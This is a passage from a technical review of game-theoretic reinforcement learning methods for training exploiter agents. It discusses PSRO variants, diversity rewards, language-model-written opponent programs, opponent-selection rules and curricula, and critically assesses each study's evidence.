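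Lanctot and colleagues found a similar difference in Leduc poker when they compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a network to play the average of its past strategies. NFSP eventually became less exploitable, but PSRO won more against fixed test players, including a random player and an approximate equilibrium player.

They suggest that NFSP learned more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO randomises only once, when it picks a policy. However, PSRO's policies had trained specifically to exploit others' flaws. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

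The best settings for the two goals also differed. In a parallel version of PSRO, Lanctot and colleagues guaranteed every policy a minimum share of the training mixture. Exploitability was lowest when these minimum shares added up to 40%, but winnings against the approximate equilibrium player were highest when they added up to 10%.

The best evidence that a PSRO population helps with unfamiliar players comes from the laser-tag experiments. Ordinary learners lost a third or more of their reward when paired with agents from other training runs. Learners trained with the parallel version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels against mixtures of policies from the same and lower levels, lost only 5.5% to 15%.

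On the hardest map, three levels reduced the loss to 25%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15%, so most of the benefit came from the first five levels. However, the unfamiliar agents had trained with the same method, and the experiment did not measure how quickly the agents adapted.

### The cost of the payoff table

Each new policy has to play all the others before PSRO can solve the small game again. If each of $N$ players has $M$ policies and every combination needs $K$ games, Liu and colleagues calculate that the latest additions require

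$$\big(M^N - (M-1)^N\big) \times K$$

games. With ten policies per player and 1,000 games per combination, a two-player game needs 19,000 new games and a four-player game needs 3.4 million. Training a best response usually takes only about 10,000, according to Liu and colleagues.

Their own method avoids these extra games by limiting the number of active policies and estimating payoffs from games already played in training. When the limit is reached, it groups the policies by strength and removes the weakest member of the weakest group. It does this instead of removing the policy with the lowest average payoff because a policy that loses to several weak players may be the only one that beats the strongest.

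Removing weak policies makes sense when the aim is to find an equilibrium, but they might be useful for training an exploiter, which needs to learn to take advantage of their mistakes.

### Rewarding unusual payoffs

PSRO can use many iterations on policies that add little, so several variants reward each new policy for differing from the existing ones. Many of these variants measure difference by comparing payoffs. A policy's results against every member of the opponent's population form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Mixing policies produces the points between them, and the region of all reachable points is called the gamescape.

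One of the rewards that Yao and colleagues review is the distance from a new policy's point to this region:

$$\text{Div}(\pi') = \min_{\beta} \, \lVert M^\top \beta - m \rVert$$

The vector $m$ lists the new policy's payoffs, $M$ is the payoff table of the existing policies, and $\beta$ is a set of mixing weights. A new policy gets no reward if some mixture of the existing policies already produces the same payoffs.

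This seems better suited to games than comparing whole sequences of actions, because it ignores differences that never affect the result. But Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing population exploitability. Their proof uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has three upgraded moves. Each works like the ordinary move but wins what would have been a tie, so upgraded rock beats rock.

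Suppose this player's population contains scissors, upgraded rock and upgraded paper. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two, but nothing that ever plays scissors. The player can now add one of two candidates:

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Upgraded rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Upgraded paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
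| Candidate: upgraded scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half upgraded rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The payoff reward uses only the first two columns, because no member of the opponent's population plays scissors. Upgraded scissors has the same payoffs as ordinary scissors in those columns, so it gets no reward. The blend of rock and upgraded rock gets a reward because no existing mixture can produce its payoffs.

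The blend is nevertheless useless, because it never does better than upgraded rock and does worse against rock. With or without the blend, the existing population can guarantee an average of 0.2 points per round against any opponent. Adding upgraded scissors raises this to 1/3, the most that any strategy can guarantee. Yao and colleagues' measure, the average exploitability of both players' populations, falls from 0.40 to 0.33 with upgraded scissors and stays at 0.40 with the blend.

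They also warn that the payoff reward can encourage a policy to lose on purpose, because an unusual loss enlarges the gamescape as much as an unusual win.

Neither candidate adds much for an exploiter playing the other side. Rock is the best response to both kinds of scissors, and paper is the best response to both upgraded rock and the blend. Upgraded scissors completes the population, but the exploiter doesn't have to learn a new counter-strategy for it.

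### Distance from every mixture

Yao and colleagues propose measuring how far a new policy's behaviour is from every mixture of existing policies. They call the set of these mixtures the policy hull. Enlarging the hull can never increase population exploitability, because all the earlier mixtures remain available. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains each new policy to maximise

$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi_k \in H} \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(s) \,\|\, \pi_k(s)\big)\big]$$

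The first term is the new policy's payoff against the opponent's current mixture $\sigma$. In the second term, $H$ is the policy hull, and the KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ in situation $s$. The average is over situations that arise when the new policy plays, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to diversity.

PSD-PSRO compares a new policy with mixtures of earlier ones, while L2E compares it with one earlier opponent at a time, and this affects which policies count as diverse. If the population already contains always-rock and always-paper, a player who chooses between rock and paper at random differs from each of them but is a mixture of both, so PSD-PSRO gives it no diversity reward. A player who sometimes chooses scissors does get one.

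Yao and colleagues proved that if the method always finds the best solution to this objective, the hull stops growing only once it contains an equilibrium. In practice, a neural network finds an approximate solution, and the program compares it with a sample of mixtures instead of the whole hull. The sample can miss the closest mixture, so the measured distance may be too large.

They tested PSD-PSRO on a payoff table for 888 StarCraft II policies, on Leduc poker and on other games. On the StarCraft II table and in Leduc poker, it reduced population exploitability further than the methods they compared it with. In an eight-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards simultaneously to win prizes, exploitability took too much computation to calculate, so they played the final agents against each other. PSD-PSRO won 57.8% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63.0% against a version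 that trains several responses in parallel, and 64.2% against a payoff-based diversity method by Balduzzi and colleagues.

The payoff-based method also lost 61.3% of its games to ordinary PSRO. This result supports the theoretical criticism, but the Leduc and Goofspiel comparisons included no other payoff-based method. The best value of $\lambda$ varied between games, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it.

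Later results were less favourable to PSD-PSRO. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, using several rules for choosing the training mixture. When both methods trained against an equal mixture of all policies, PSD-PSRO's final population exploitability was 0.149 and PSRO's was 0.230. When both trained against the equilibrium of the small game, the figures were 0.211 and 0.193, so the diversity reward brought no clear benefit.

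### Why payoffs inside the population are not enough

Zhang and colleagues trace PSRO's slow progress to how it chooses the training mixture. Most versions choose it using only the payoffs between existing policies, which contain no information about the rest of the game.

PSRO may have to add every strategy in a game before it finds the equilibrium. For example, suppose a game has 100 strategies, numbered 0 to 99, and each beats the one just below it by 1 point and all those further down by 0.1. Strategy 99 beats every other strategy, so it is the equilibrium. If PSRO starts with strategy 0, the best response is strategy 1, which wins 1 point where strategy 99 would win only 0.1. Strategy 1 is then the equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far, and the best response to it is strategy 2. PSRO continues this way, adding one strategy at a time, until it reaches strategy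 99. Until then, population exploitability can't fall below 0.1, because strategy 99 wins at least that much against any mixture of the others.

Zhang and colleagues proved that every rule of this type has a similar weakness. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. This holds even if PSRO finds exact best responses.

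The proof builds the game while PSRO is running. The rule for choosing a mixture depends only on payoffs within the population, so the other payoffs can remain undecided until it has chosen one. The proof then adds a new strategy that is the best response to this mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy so far. Repeating this until there are $N$ strategies makes the last one the equilibrium, because it beats all the others.

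Such games aren't necessarily hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for some of them, a different rule reaches an equilibrium after at most $S + 2$ additions, where $S$ is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses, so three additions are enough if it uses only one. That rule needs payoffs from the whole game, so the proof shows that a short sequence of additions exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

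A shortcut isn't always desirable for training an exploiter. In the 100-strategy game, a perfect shortcut would produce only strategy 99, which has a population exploitability of 0 on its own, so an exploiter couldn't learn to win anything from it. The slow method also produces strategies 0 to 98, which each have a different best response, so the exploiter has 99 different best responses to learn.

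### Keeping the addition that helps most

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidates in each round and keeps the one that most reduces population exploitability. In Leduc poker, it works as follows:

1. It creates 16 mixtures of the existing policies. One is the equilibrium of the small game, and the rest have random weights.
2. It trains a response to each mixture. A single neural network learns all 16, with the mixture as part of its input.
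3. It adds each response to a separate copy of the population and estimates that copy's population exploitability.
4. It keeps the response with the best score, along with the best response that it trained while making the estimate.

The program estimates population exploitability by repeatedly adjusting a mixture of opponents to lose less while another network learns to beat it. This estimate is noisy, so a candidate can appear to help even though the final mixture hardly uses it. The score therefore includes a larger penalty for candidates with little weight in the mixture.

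With this rule, the program would choose correctly between the two candidates in Yao and colleagues' example, because it would test them against an opponent who can play scissors. But it can only choose among the responses it has trained.

On a family of games that can force ordinary PSRO to add every strategy, Zhang and colleagues proved that the expected number of additions is at most

$$2 + \frac{2S}{1 - (1-c)^{K-1}}$$

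where $K$ is the number of candidates and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to a particular missing equilibrium strategy. With many candidates and a single equilibrium strategy, the bound approaches four additions, however many strategies the game has. But $c$ depends on the game and could be very small.

Every method in the experiments had the same number of game steps, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it used to compare candidates. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs.

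| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal mixture | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, AlphaRank mixture | 0.244 | 0.132 |

NeuPL stores the whole population in a single network, and AlphaRank is another way of weighting policies. Combining the two gave an early lead but much less improvement afterwards. Global PSRO also did better than standard PSRO in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, standard PSRO with the equilibrium mixture did slightly better, probably because its population soon covered most of the game.

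The selection step appears to produce most of the improvement. Performance dropped the most when Zhang and colleagues picked a candidate at random or trained only one. Replacing the estimates of population exploitability with exact values helped only modestly, so the estimates were already good enough to rank the candidates. Rewarding some candidates for diversity also helped, particularly in Leduc poker.

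Zhang and colleagues did not train an exploiter on these populations. Global PSRO discards 15 of the 16 candidates in each round, and some of them may have weaknesses that would be useful for training an exploiter. A method for generating an exploiter's training opponents could produce the same candidates but score them by how much the exploiter improves after playing them.

### Opponents written as code

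A language model can also produce the best response by writing a program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps PSRO's loop but replaces reinforcement learning with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 20 iterations, the model receives the rules of the game and usually the source code or a summary of existing opponents. It then writes a Python program to beat their equilibrium mixture.

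Hennes and colleagues tried three ways of producing the program:

- **Single attempt.** The model writes one program, which goes straight into the population.
- **Linear refinement.** If the program loses to the mixture, the model rewrites it up to ten times, stopping once it no longer loses.
- **AlphaEvolve.** An evolutionary system maintains many programs, asks a language model to modify them and favours those that score highest against the mixture.

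They tested the resulting mixtures in 1,000-round matches against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues collected. The table gives the average points won per match and the largest average loss to any of the 43. Hennes and colleagues call the second figure "within population exploitability". It covers only these test programs, whereas the population exploitability that Yao and colleagues define allows any opponent.

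| Method | Information about opponents | Average points won | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Descriptions | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear refinement | Descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Linear refinement | Source code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Single attempt | Descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Single attempt | None | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | Training games | −108.9 | 423.2 |

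AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst-case loss but won less than a third as much as linear refinement with source code. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the equilibrium mixture, which gives weak opponents little or no weight, so the search barely rewards a program for learning to exploit them. AlphaEvolve is the strongest optimiser of the three, and it concentrates on not losing to the strong opponents that remain. Linear refinement stops as soon as a program breaks even, which may preserve more of the model's original ideas for exploiting weak players.

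The single attempt without information about opponents won 135.3 points per match, which supports this explanation. Much of the skill at exploiting weak players must have come from the language model's existing knowledge. Adding descriptions of opponents hardly changed the average but reduced the largest loss from 614 to 67. In this experiment, the growing population mainly helped the programs avoid heavy losses.

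The drop in winnings is clearer than the gain in safety. The two largest losses are reported as 25.2 ± 20.3 and 37.7 ± 10.6, so the difference between them could be chance. AlphaEvolve also received descriptions, while the other variant received source code. Linear refinement won 99.3 points with descriptions, so the type of information may account for part of the difference in winnings.

A player can win more in this game without risking larger losses. Contextual regret minimisation, an older learning algorithm in the same comparison, won 164.8 points per match with a largest loss of only 16.3, and both figures are better than those of the two language-model methods. PSRO with neural networks did much worse than random play, which would average about zero, so it is a weak baseline for judging how much the language model helped.

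The choice of opponents shown to the model also affected the results. When the prompt included source code from the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium, linear refinement's largest loss was 37.7. When it included only opponents above a minimum weight, the largest loss rose to 183.2 and the average fell to 57.3 points. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the model overfits to a single opponent. The pattern did not hold when the prompt used descriptions instead of source code. In that case, showing five opponents gave a larger worst-case loss than showing all of them.

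The trade-off also disappeared in Leduc poker. In 100-hand matches, AlphaEvolve won the most on average of the three variants, at 49.3 chips, and had the smallest loss to a near-equilibrium player, at 4.4 chips. It won 110.3 chips from a player who always calls, compared with 62.1 for the near-equilibrium strategy, but only 42.0 from a player who always folds, compared with 57.4. The tests used only three opponents, so these results provide little evidence about other styles.

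The programs are unusual training opponents because many of them adapt during a match. The program with the highest average in rock-paper-scissors, 238.3 points per match, uses 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. It weights each predictor's vote by its recent score raised to the fifth power, so a predictor with twice the score has 32 times the influence. The best Leduc program estimates how often the opponent folds and then calculates whether a raise is worthwhile. It learns to bluff constantly against a player who always folds and to stop bluffing against one who always calls.

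An exploiter trained against such programs would have to learn to cope with opponents that respond to its habits, which fixed strategies cannot teach. The programs also take little compute to run, because a finished program makes no language model calls, while a language model that chooses every move needs 1,000 calls for a single rock-paper-scissors match.

Hennes and colleagues built on LLM-PSRO, a 2025 system by Bachrach and colleagues. They say it gives the language model the opponents' full source code, generates several programs independently and keeps the best one. It has no feedback loop for improving a program. Its evaluation compared the programs only with each other, so it is hard to tell how they would perform against unfamiliar opponents.

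*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) uses a simpler sequence of opponents. Language models write search algorithms and game-specific advice in C++. Once progress against the current opponent levels off, the system freezes the best program and makes it the next opponent. This keeps raising the difficulty, but the programs train against only one opponent at a time, so they risk the same cycles as self-play.

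## Choosing which opponents to train on, and in what order

A generator soon produces more opponents than an exploiter can train against at once. L2E's pool grows to as many as 1,500 opponents, but each update of the base policy uses only 40. OEOM generates 150 opponents and passes 30 of them to the exploiter. The selection rule determines what the exploiter practises, and the order of the opponents can matter too.

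### Equal chances for every opponent

Wu and colleagues mention no weighting when L2E draws a batch from its pool, so every opponent presumably has the same chance.

This fits poorly with Hard-OSG, which builds each opponent to target the base policy's current weaknesses. Halfway through training, the pool holds about 750 opponents, so a new one has only a 5% chance of appearing in the next batch. The weakness it targets may be gone by the time the learner plays it. Over a full run, an opponent from the first iteration appears about 50 times, and one from the halfway point appears five or six times. The learner therefore gets plenty of practice against old opponents, but most of them were built when it was much worse at adapting.

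### Opponents that the learner loses to

AlphaStar's league instead chose past players according to how often the learner beat them, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. If $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against opponent $B$, the probability of playing $B$ next is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two choices for the function $f$. The first, $f(x) = (1-x)^p$ with $p$ above zero, favours opponents that beat the learner, and a larger $p$ makes this preference stronger. The second, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, is largest at a win rate of 50% and so favours evenly matched opponents.

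Both functions are zero when the learner always wins. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAESTRO* that if the learner wins all its first games against an opponent, it will never play that opponent again. It could then forget how to beat that opponent, but its recorded win rate would stay at 100% because the rate only changes when the two play. To prevent this, they add a small constant to every opponent's probability of being chosen.

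*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses the even weighting with two such safeguards. It spreads 10% of the probability equally over all opponents, and it estimates win rates cautiously, so that 32 wins in 32 games count as 97%. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) uses separate test games to keep the win rates up to date.

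### Covering the range of exploitability

OEOM and StratFormer choose opponents without considering the learner's results. Jing and colleagues train a best response to each of OEOM's opponents and measure how much the opponent earns against it. They rank the opponents by this figure and select about every fifth one, for a total of 30 out of 150. The selected opponents range from those that lose heavily to a best response to those that remain competitive against it.

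Caen and colleagues instead space StratFormer's 50 training opponents evenly by exact exploitability, from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. This represents weak and strong opponents equally, however many of each the generator produced. With equal steps in rank, if most of the candidates were nearly perfect players, most of the selected ones would be too.

### Opponents with the most left to gain

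Regret is the gap between what a best response to an opponent would earn and what the learner earns now. It is high when the opponent has a serious weakness that the learner has not yet found, but it is also above zero when the learner loses to an equilibrium player.

MAESTRO uses regret to choose both an opponent and a layout for the game, such as a maze or a racetrack. The opponents are past versions of the learner. For each one, MAESTRO stores the layouts on which the learner's regret was highest. The opponent with the highest regret on any stored layout is the most likely choice for the next game. Every other opponent has a probability of $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of opponents and $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the experiments.

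Samvelyan and colleagues use a small example to show why the program has to choose the opponent and the layout together. In a table of three opponents and four layouts, the opponent and the layout that each have the highest average regret give a regret of 0.4 when paired. Another pair has a regret of 0.6, although neither its opponent nor its layout has the highest average.

### The rules applied to five opponents

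Consider a game with a fixed layout in which two equally good players each win half the time. The pool contains five opponents with these invented win rates:

| Opponent | Learner wins | Best response wins | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| Caller | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| Raiser | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Trapper | 45% | 90% | 45 |
| Expert | 30% | 50% | 20 |

The Expert plays an equilibrium strategy. The Trapper beats the learner slightly more than half the time, but has a large weakness that the learner has not found. The next table shows each opponent's share of the training games, in rounded percentages. OEOM and StratFormer keep three of the five opponents and play them equally often.

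| Rule | Novice | Caller | Raiser | Trapper | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2E, equal chances | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AlphaStar, hard opponents ($p = 2$) | 0.2 | 6 | 16 | 30 | 48 |
| AlphaStar, even opponents | 5 | 20 | 26 | 27 | 23 |
| OEOM, equal steps in rank | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| StratFormer, equal steps in exploitability | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| MAESTRO, highest regret | 2 | 2 | 2 | 92 | 2 |

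AlphaStar's hard weighting assigns almost half of the games to the Expert. The learner can stop losing to the Expert but can never gain an advantage, so this weighting is better for training an agent that should be hard to beat than for training an exploiter. The shares depend heavily on the exponent $p$. With $p = 1/2$, which McDonald and colleagues use, the Expert's share falls to 29% and the Novice's rises to 8%.

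MAESTRO concentrates on the Trapper, where the learner has the most to gain. Once the learner wins 85% of its games against the Trapper, regret there drops to 5 points and MAESTRO favours the Raiser instead. This risks training the learner almost entirely on one style at a time.

OEOM and StratFormer both leave out the Trapper because of where it happens to fall in the ranking. With a larger selection, they would probably include a similar opponent, but neither can give the learner extra practice against it. However, their selection stays fixed as the learner changes, so it can't drift towards a few opponents.

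### Estimating regret

The table assumes that the best response's win rate is known. MAESTRO has to estimate regret, and in its laser-tag experiments it uses

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the learner has ever achieved on that layout, $V(s_t)$ is the return it currently expects from state $s_t$, and $T$ is the length of the game.

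A win in laser tag is worth 1 point, so $R_{\max}$ is about 1 once the learner has won a single game, and the estimate then grows as the learner's expected result gets worse. The estimate differs from AlphaStar's hard weighting mainly by giving a low score to situations in which the learner has never won. This helps avoid impossible tasks, such as mazes where walls separate the two players. But in the example above, a learner that had beaten all five opponents at least once would get the highest estimate for the Expert rather than the Trapper.

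Games of chance make this worse. In one round of rock-paper-scissors against a uniformly random player, the expected return is 0, but the best return seen soon reaches 1. The estimated regret is then 1, although the true regret is 0. A poker exploiter would need an estimate based on average winnings, which again requires the compute to train a best response.

*ROTATE* (2025) applies regret to cooperative games and generates new teammates during training instead of choosing from a fixed set. It selects for teammates with whom the learner has high regret, whereas some earlier methods measured regret between the generated teammates. A teammate can raise regret by sabotaging the task in certain situations, which teaches the learner little. *ROTATE* therefore requires teammates to play competently from the states the learner reaches, not only from the start of the game.

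### Tests of the selection rules

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with two variants that differ only in how they choose the opponent. One chose at random and the other used AlphaStar's win-rate rule. Averaged over ten training runs, MAESTRO learned faster and produced more robust agents than both. This is a fairly clean test, but the games took place on many different layouts, so the result may not carry over to a game with only one, such as poker.

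The evidence for win-rate weighting is mixed. McDonald and colleagues trained agents for a simplified fighting game in which players try to land a decisive hit. In one version, the agent played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against up to 16 past copies, playing more often against the copies that beat it. On average, these agents beat agents trained with every other method tested, including ordinary self-play with PPO.

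McDonald and colleagues then trained a new opponent to exploit each agent. The agents trained against prioritised opponents were not significantly harder to exploit than the ordinary ones. One ordinary version used the same learning rate and schedule for encouraging random actions as the prioritised version, so the two differed mainly in how their opponents were chosen. However, the researchers tuned all the methods only roughly and drew no firm conclusions about which is best.

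*Syllabus* (2024) found no difference in laser tag between training against the current policy, sampling past copies uniformly, and weighting them by win rate. However, it measured only how often each agent beat a player that acted randomly, which is an easy test. It also saved a copy only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, so there were few opponents to choose from.

None of these learners trained to adapt to an opponent over several games. For an exploiter, the relevant win rate or regret would be the one it reaches after adapting, and measuring that for every opponent in a large pool would take many more games.

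### From weak opponents to strong ones

ICE presents its opponents in order from weak to near-equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect this to make training faster and more stable than a random order. ICE takes most of these opponents from different points in an algorithm's search for an equilibrium and keeps them in that order. The search algorithms include PSRO and counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts a strategy towards actions that would have earned more.

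ICE also uses opponents whose action probabilities are random in every situation. Calculating the exploitability of each one would take too long, so ICE inserts them into the sequence at regular intervals, assuming that most are easy to exploit.

The order in which PSRO adds policies may not match their difficulty very well. The mixtures it computes generally approach an equilibrium, but each new policy is a best response and can be highly exploitable, even at the end. In rock-paper-scissors, the last policy added was always-scissors, which loses every round to always-rock. The assumption that random opponents are easy to exploit is also doubtful, since L2E had trouble exploiting the random Leduc player.

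Training on one opponent after another can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill because training on a new task changes the weights the old skill used. ICE therefore trains for a fixed share of the time on opponents from earlier in the sequence. Once it has introduced every opponent, it picks among them at random, so the planned order affects only the first part of training.

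To test this curriculum, Li and colleagues trained another model on a random sequence of opponents and compared it with the curriculum-trained model in two-player Kuhn poker. Both models adapted to new opponents, but the curriculum-trained model consistently earned more against both training and held-out opponents. The comparison covers only one seat in a very small game. The second model may also have trained without the repeated practice on earlier opponents, in which case the order alone would not explain the difference.

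Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, adjust the difficulty to the learner's progress instead of fixing the sequence in advance. They measure an opponent's difficulty $D_j$ by how often it beats a particular rule-based program. The probability of choosing that opponent is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(D_j - \mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

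where $\mu_k$ is the current target difficulty and $\sigma_c$ controls how far the choice can stray from it. Whenever the learner wins more than half of its test games against the rule-based program, the target rises by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.8.

This lets training speed up or slow down, but the target never falls if the learner gets worse. It also reduces difficulty to a single number. An opponent that rarely beats the rule-based program could still be difficult for this learner.

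Their experiment doesn't show whether the curriculum helps. The version without it reached a high win rate but played against opponents of fixed difficulty, while the full method's opponents kept getting harder. The researchers attribute the high win rate to overfitting. Testing both versions against the same new opponents would have shown whether they are right.

### Learning to predict before learning to exploit

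StratFormer changes the task during training instead of ordering the opponents by strength. It begins as a network that imitates the equilibrium strategy and agrees with it on 96% of actions. Caen and colleagues then train it in two phases:

1. **Prediction.** The agent plays the equilibrium strategy, with a random action 15% of the time, while the network learns to predict what the opponent will do. The random actions show it how opponents react to unusual play.
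2. **Exploitation.** The agent plays its own policy and learns from a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each opponent. It continues to practise prediction, with a quarter of the earlier weight.

The first phase ended when the prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, stayed below 0.65 for three checks in a row. Assigning equal probability to three actions would give 1.10. The error can't reach zero because the opponents choose some actions at random. The error kept falling in the second phase, to about 0.59, so learning to exploit did not interfere with prediction. In both phases, a tenth of the training sessions used an equilibrium opponent.

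Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer in Leduc poker against 12 held-out opponents, with three trials of 3,000 hands each, and dealt the same cards to an equilibrium player. On average, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium player, and it did better against 8 of the 12 opponents. The difference ranged from a gain of 0.821 against the stronger maniac to a loss of 0.171 against the milder over-caller.

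The maniac accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The average gain over the other 11 opponents is only 0.041. A best response to each of the 12 would have won 0.46 per hand on average, so StratFormer obtained a little under a quarter of what was available.

The reported 95% margins are too narrow for three trials. Seven of the gains and two of the losses exceed them, but the usual correction for such a small sample makes the margins about 2.2 times as wide. Only five gains and one loss, the one against the over-caller, exceed the corrected margins.

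The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method changed or removed:

| Version | Average gain | Result against equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.106 | −0.050 |
| No phases, best-response targets only | 0.102 | −0.101 |
| No phases, equal weight on both targets | −0.042 | 0.010 |
| Less weight on prediction in the second phase | 0.061 | −0.283 |
| Training only on the agent's own turns | 0.051 | −0.085 |
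| Stronger pull towards equilibrium | 0.009 | −0.166 |
| Penalty for every non-equilibrium action | −0.004 | −0.008 |

Removing the phases while training only on best responses barely changed the average gain but doubled the loss to an equilibrium player. There are several reasons to doubt the apparent implication that the phases make the agent safer without making it a better exploiter.

First, this version also dropped the equilibrium strategy as a training target, and that change alone could explain the larger loss. A better comparison would remove the phases but keep the mixture that depends on each opponent's exploitability.

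The two losses may also be measured differently. The full method's −0.050 is its result minus that of an equilibrium player with the same cards, while its actual result was −0.086. If the −0.101 is also an actual result, as its label in the paper suggests, the loss grew by less than a fifth.

The changed versions were also tested on fewer hands, in one trial of 1,500 instead of three trials of 3,000 each. This would make the margin of error about 2.4 times as wide, enough to hide a difference of 0.05. The figures may be unreliable, because the version with a stronger pull towards equilibrium lost more than three times as much to the equilibrium player as the full method did.

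The largest loss came from reducing the weight on prediction during the second phase, and it is probably too big to be explained by chance alone. So the experiments support practising prediction throughout training more than practising it first.

### Training against the current policy instead

Training against old opponents takes time that an agent could spend on its current weaknesses. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tested this trade-off in a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Some agents trained only against their current policy. Others faced a mixture that included up to 20 saved copies of themselves, or a fixed rule-based program called Smart. Each run had 320,000 games.

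The table shows how often the agents trained with PPO won against three copies of each test opponent. An average player would win 25% of the time.

| Training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Agents trained with a second algorithm, which estimates the value of each action, also did best when they trained against their own current policy. Agents trained only against Smart did worse, even when they were tested against Smart. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps producing the same few situations, so the learner sees too few others.

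Patwa's explanation is that the past copies make "stale mistakes", which the learner already knows how to beat, so it learns less from playing them than from playing an opponent at its own level. Patwa thinks the extra variety might still help in a longer run.

A simpler explanation is that the methods received different amounts of data. When the current policy plays in all four seats, the learner trains on every seat's decisions. Seats occupied by past copies provide no training data, so a game that includes them could yield as little as a quarter of the data. The budget was measured in games, which gave self-play an advantage unrelated to the quality of the opponents.

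The differences are also small. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so luck in the test games could produce the 2.9-point gap against Smart. All three test opponents also follow fixed rules, which makes it hard to detect the forgetting that training against past copies is meant to prevent. AlphaStar's self-play agents showed this forgetting only in games against their own earlier versions.

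## Evidence on stable adaptation and plateaus

Wu and colleagues credit hard-to-exploit opponents with making adaptation stable and diverse opponents with raising its final level, based on an experiment that removed each kind from L2E's training. In later experiments with other learners, varied opponents also helped, but most of these experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which property of the opponents mattered.

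### L2E without hard or diverse opponents

The experiment used grid soccer, a two-player game on a 6 × 9 grid. The players start at random positions in their own areas, and one has the ball. A player scores a point by carrying the ball to the other's target, and loses the ball if both players move onto the same square. The exploiter faced two scripted opponents. The defensive one never leaves its target area, so the exploiter has to get around it to score. The aggressive one keeps trying to steal the ball and score, so the exploiter has to learn to defend.

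Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the exploiter:

| Hard opponents | Diverse opponents | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Best performance, with the fastest and steadiest improvement |
| No | Yes | More stable than with neither, but levels off below the full method |
| Yes | No | Plotted, but not described separately |
| No | No | About the same after two adaptation steps as after one |

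These results don't fit the proposed division of labour well. Diverse opponents alone reduced the instability, so stability doesn't depend only on hard opponents. Adding hard opponents then raised the final level, so they improve performance too. Comparing the full method with the version that uses only hard opponents would best show whether diversity has a separate effect, but the text doesn't discuss that comparison.

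Removing a generator also changes things besides the opponents' difficulty and diversity, any of which could affect the result. Diverse-OSG builds up to four of the five new opponents in each iteration and accounts for about 90% of the updates used to train them. Without it, the final pool shrinks from as many as 1,500 opponents to about 300, and each remaining opponent appears about five times as often in training.

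Without Hard-OSG, no opponent trains against an adapted policy. Some difficulty remains, because Diverse-OSG still rewards its opponents for beating the base policy.

Wu and colleagues measure performance by adding up the exploiter's returns against the two opponents and rescaling the sum to lie between 0 and 1. This measure would stay flat even if a second adaptation step helped against the defensive opponent and hurt equally against the aggressive one. There is no mention of error bands or the number of training runs in the figure's caption, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

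### A plateau is not always a failure

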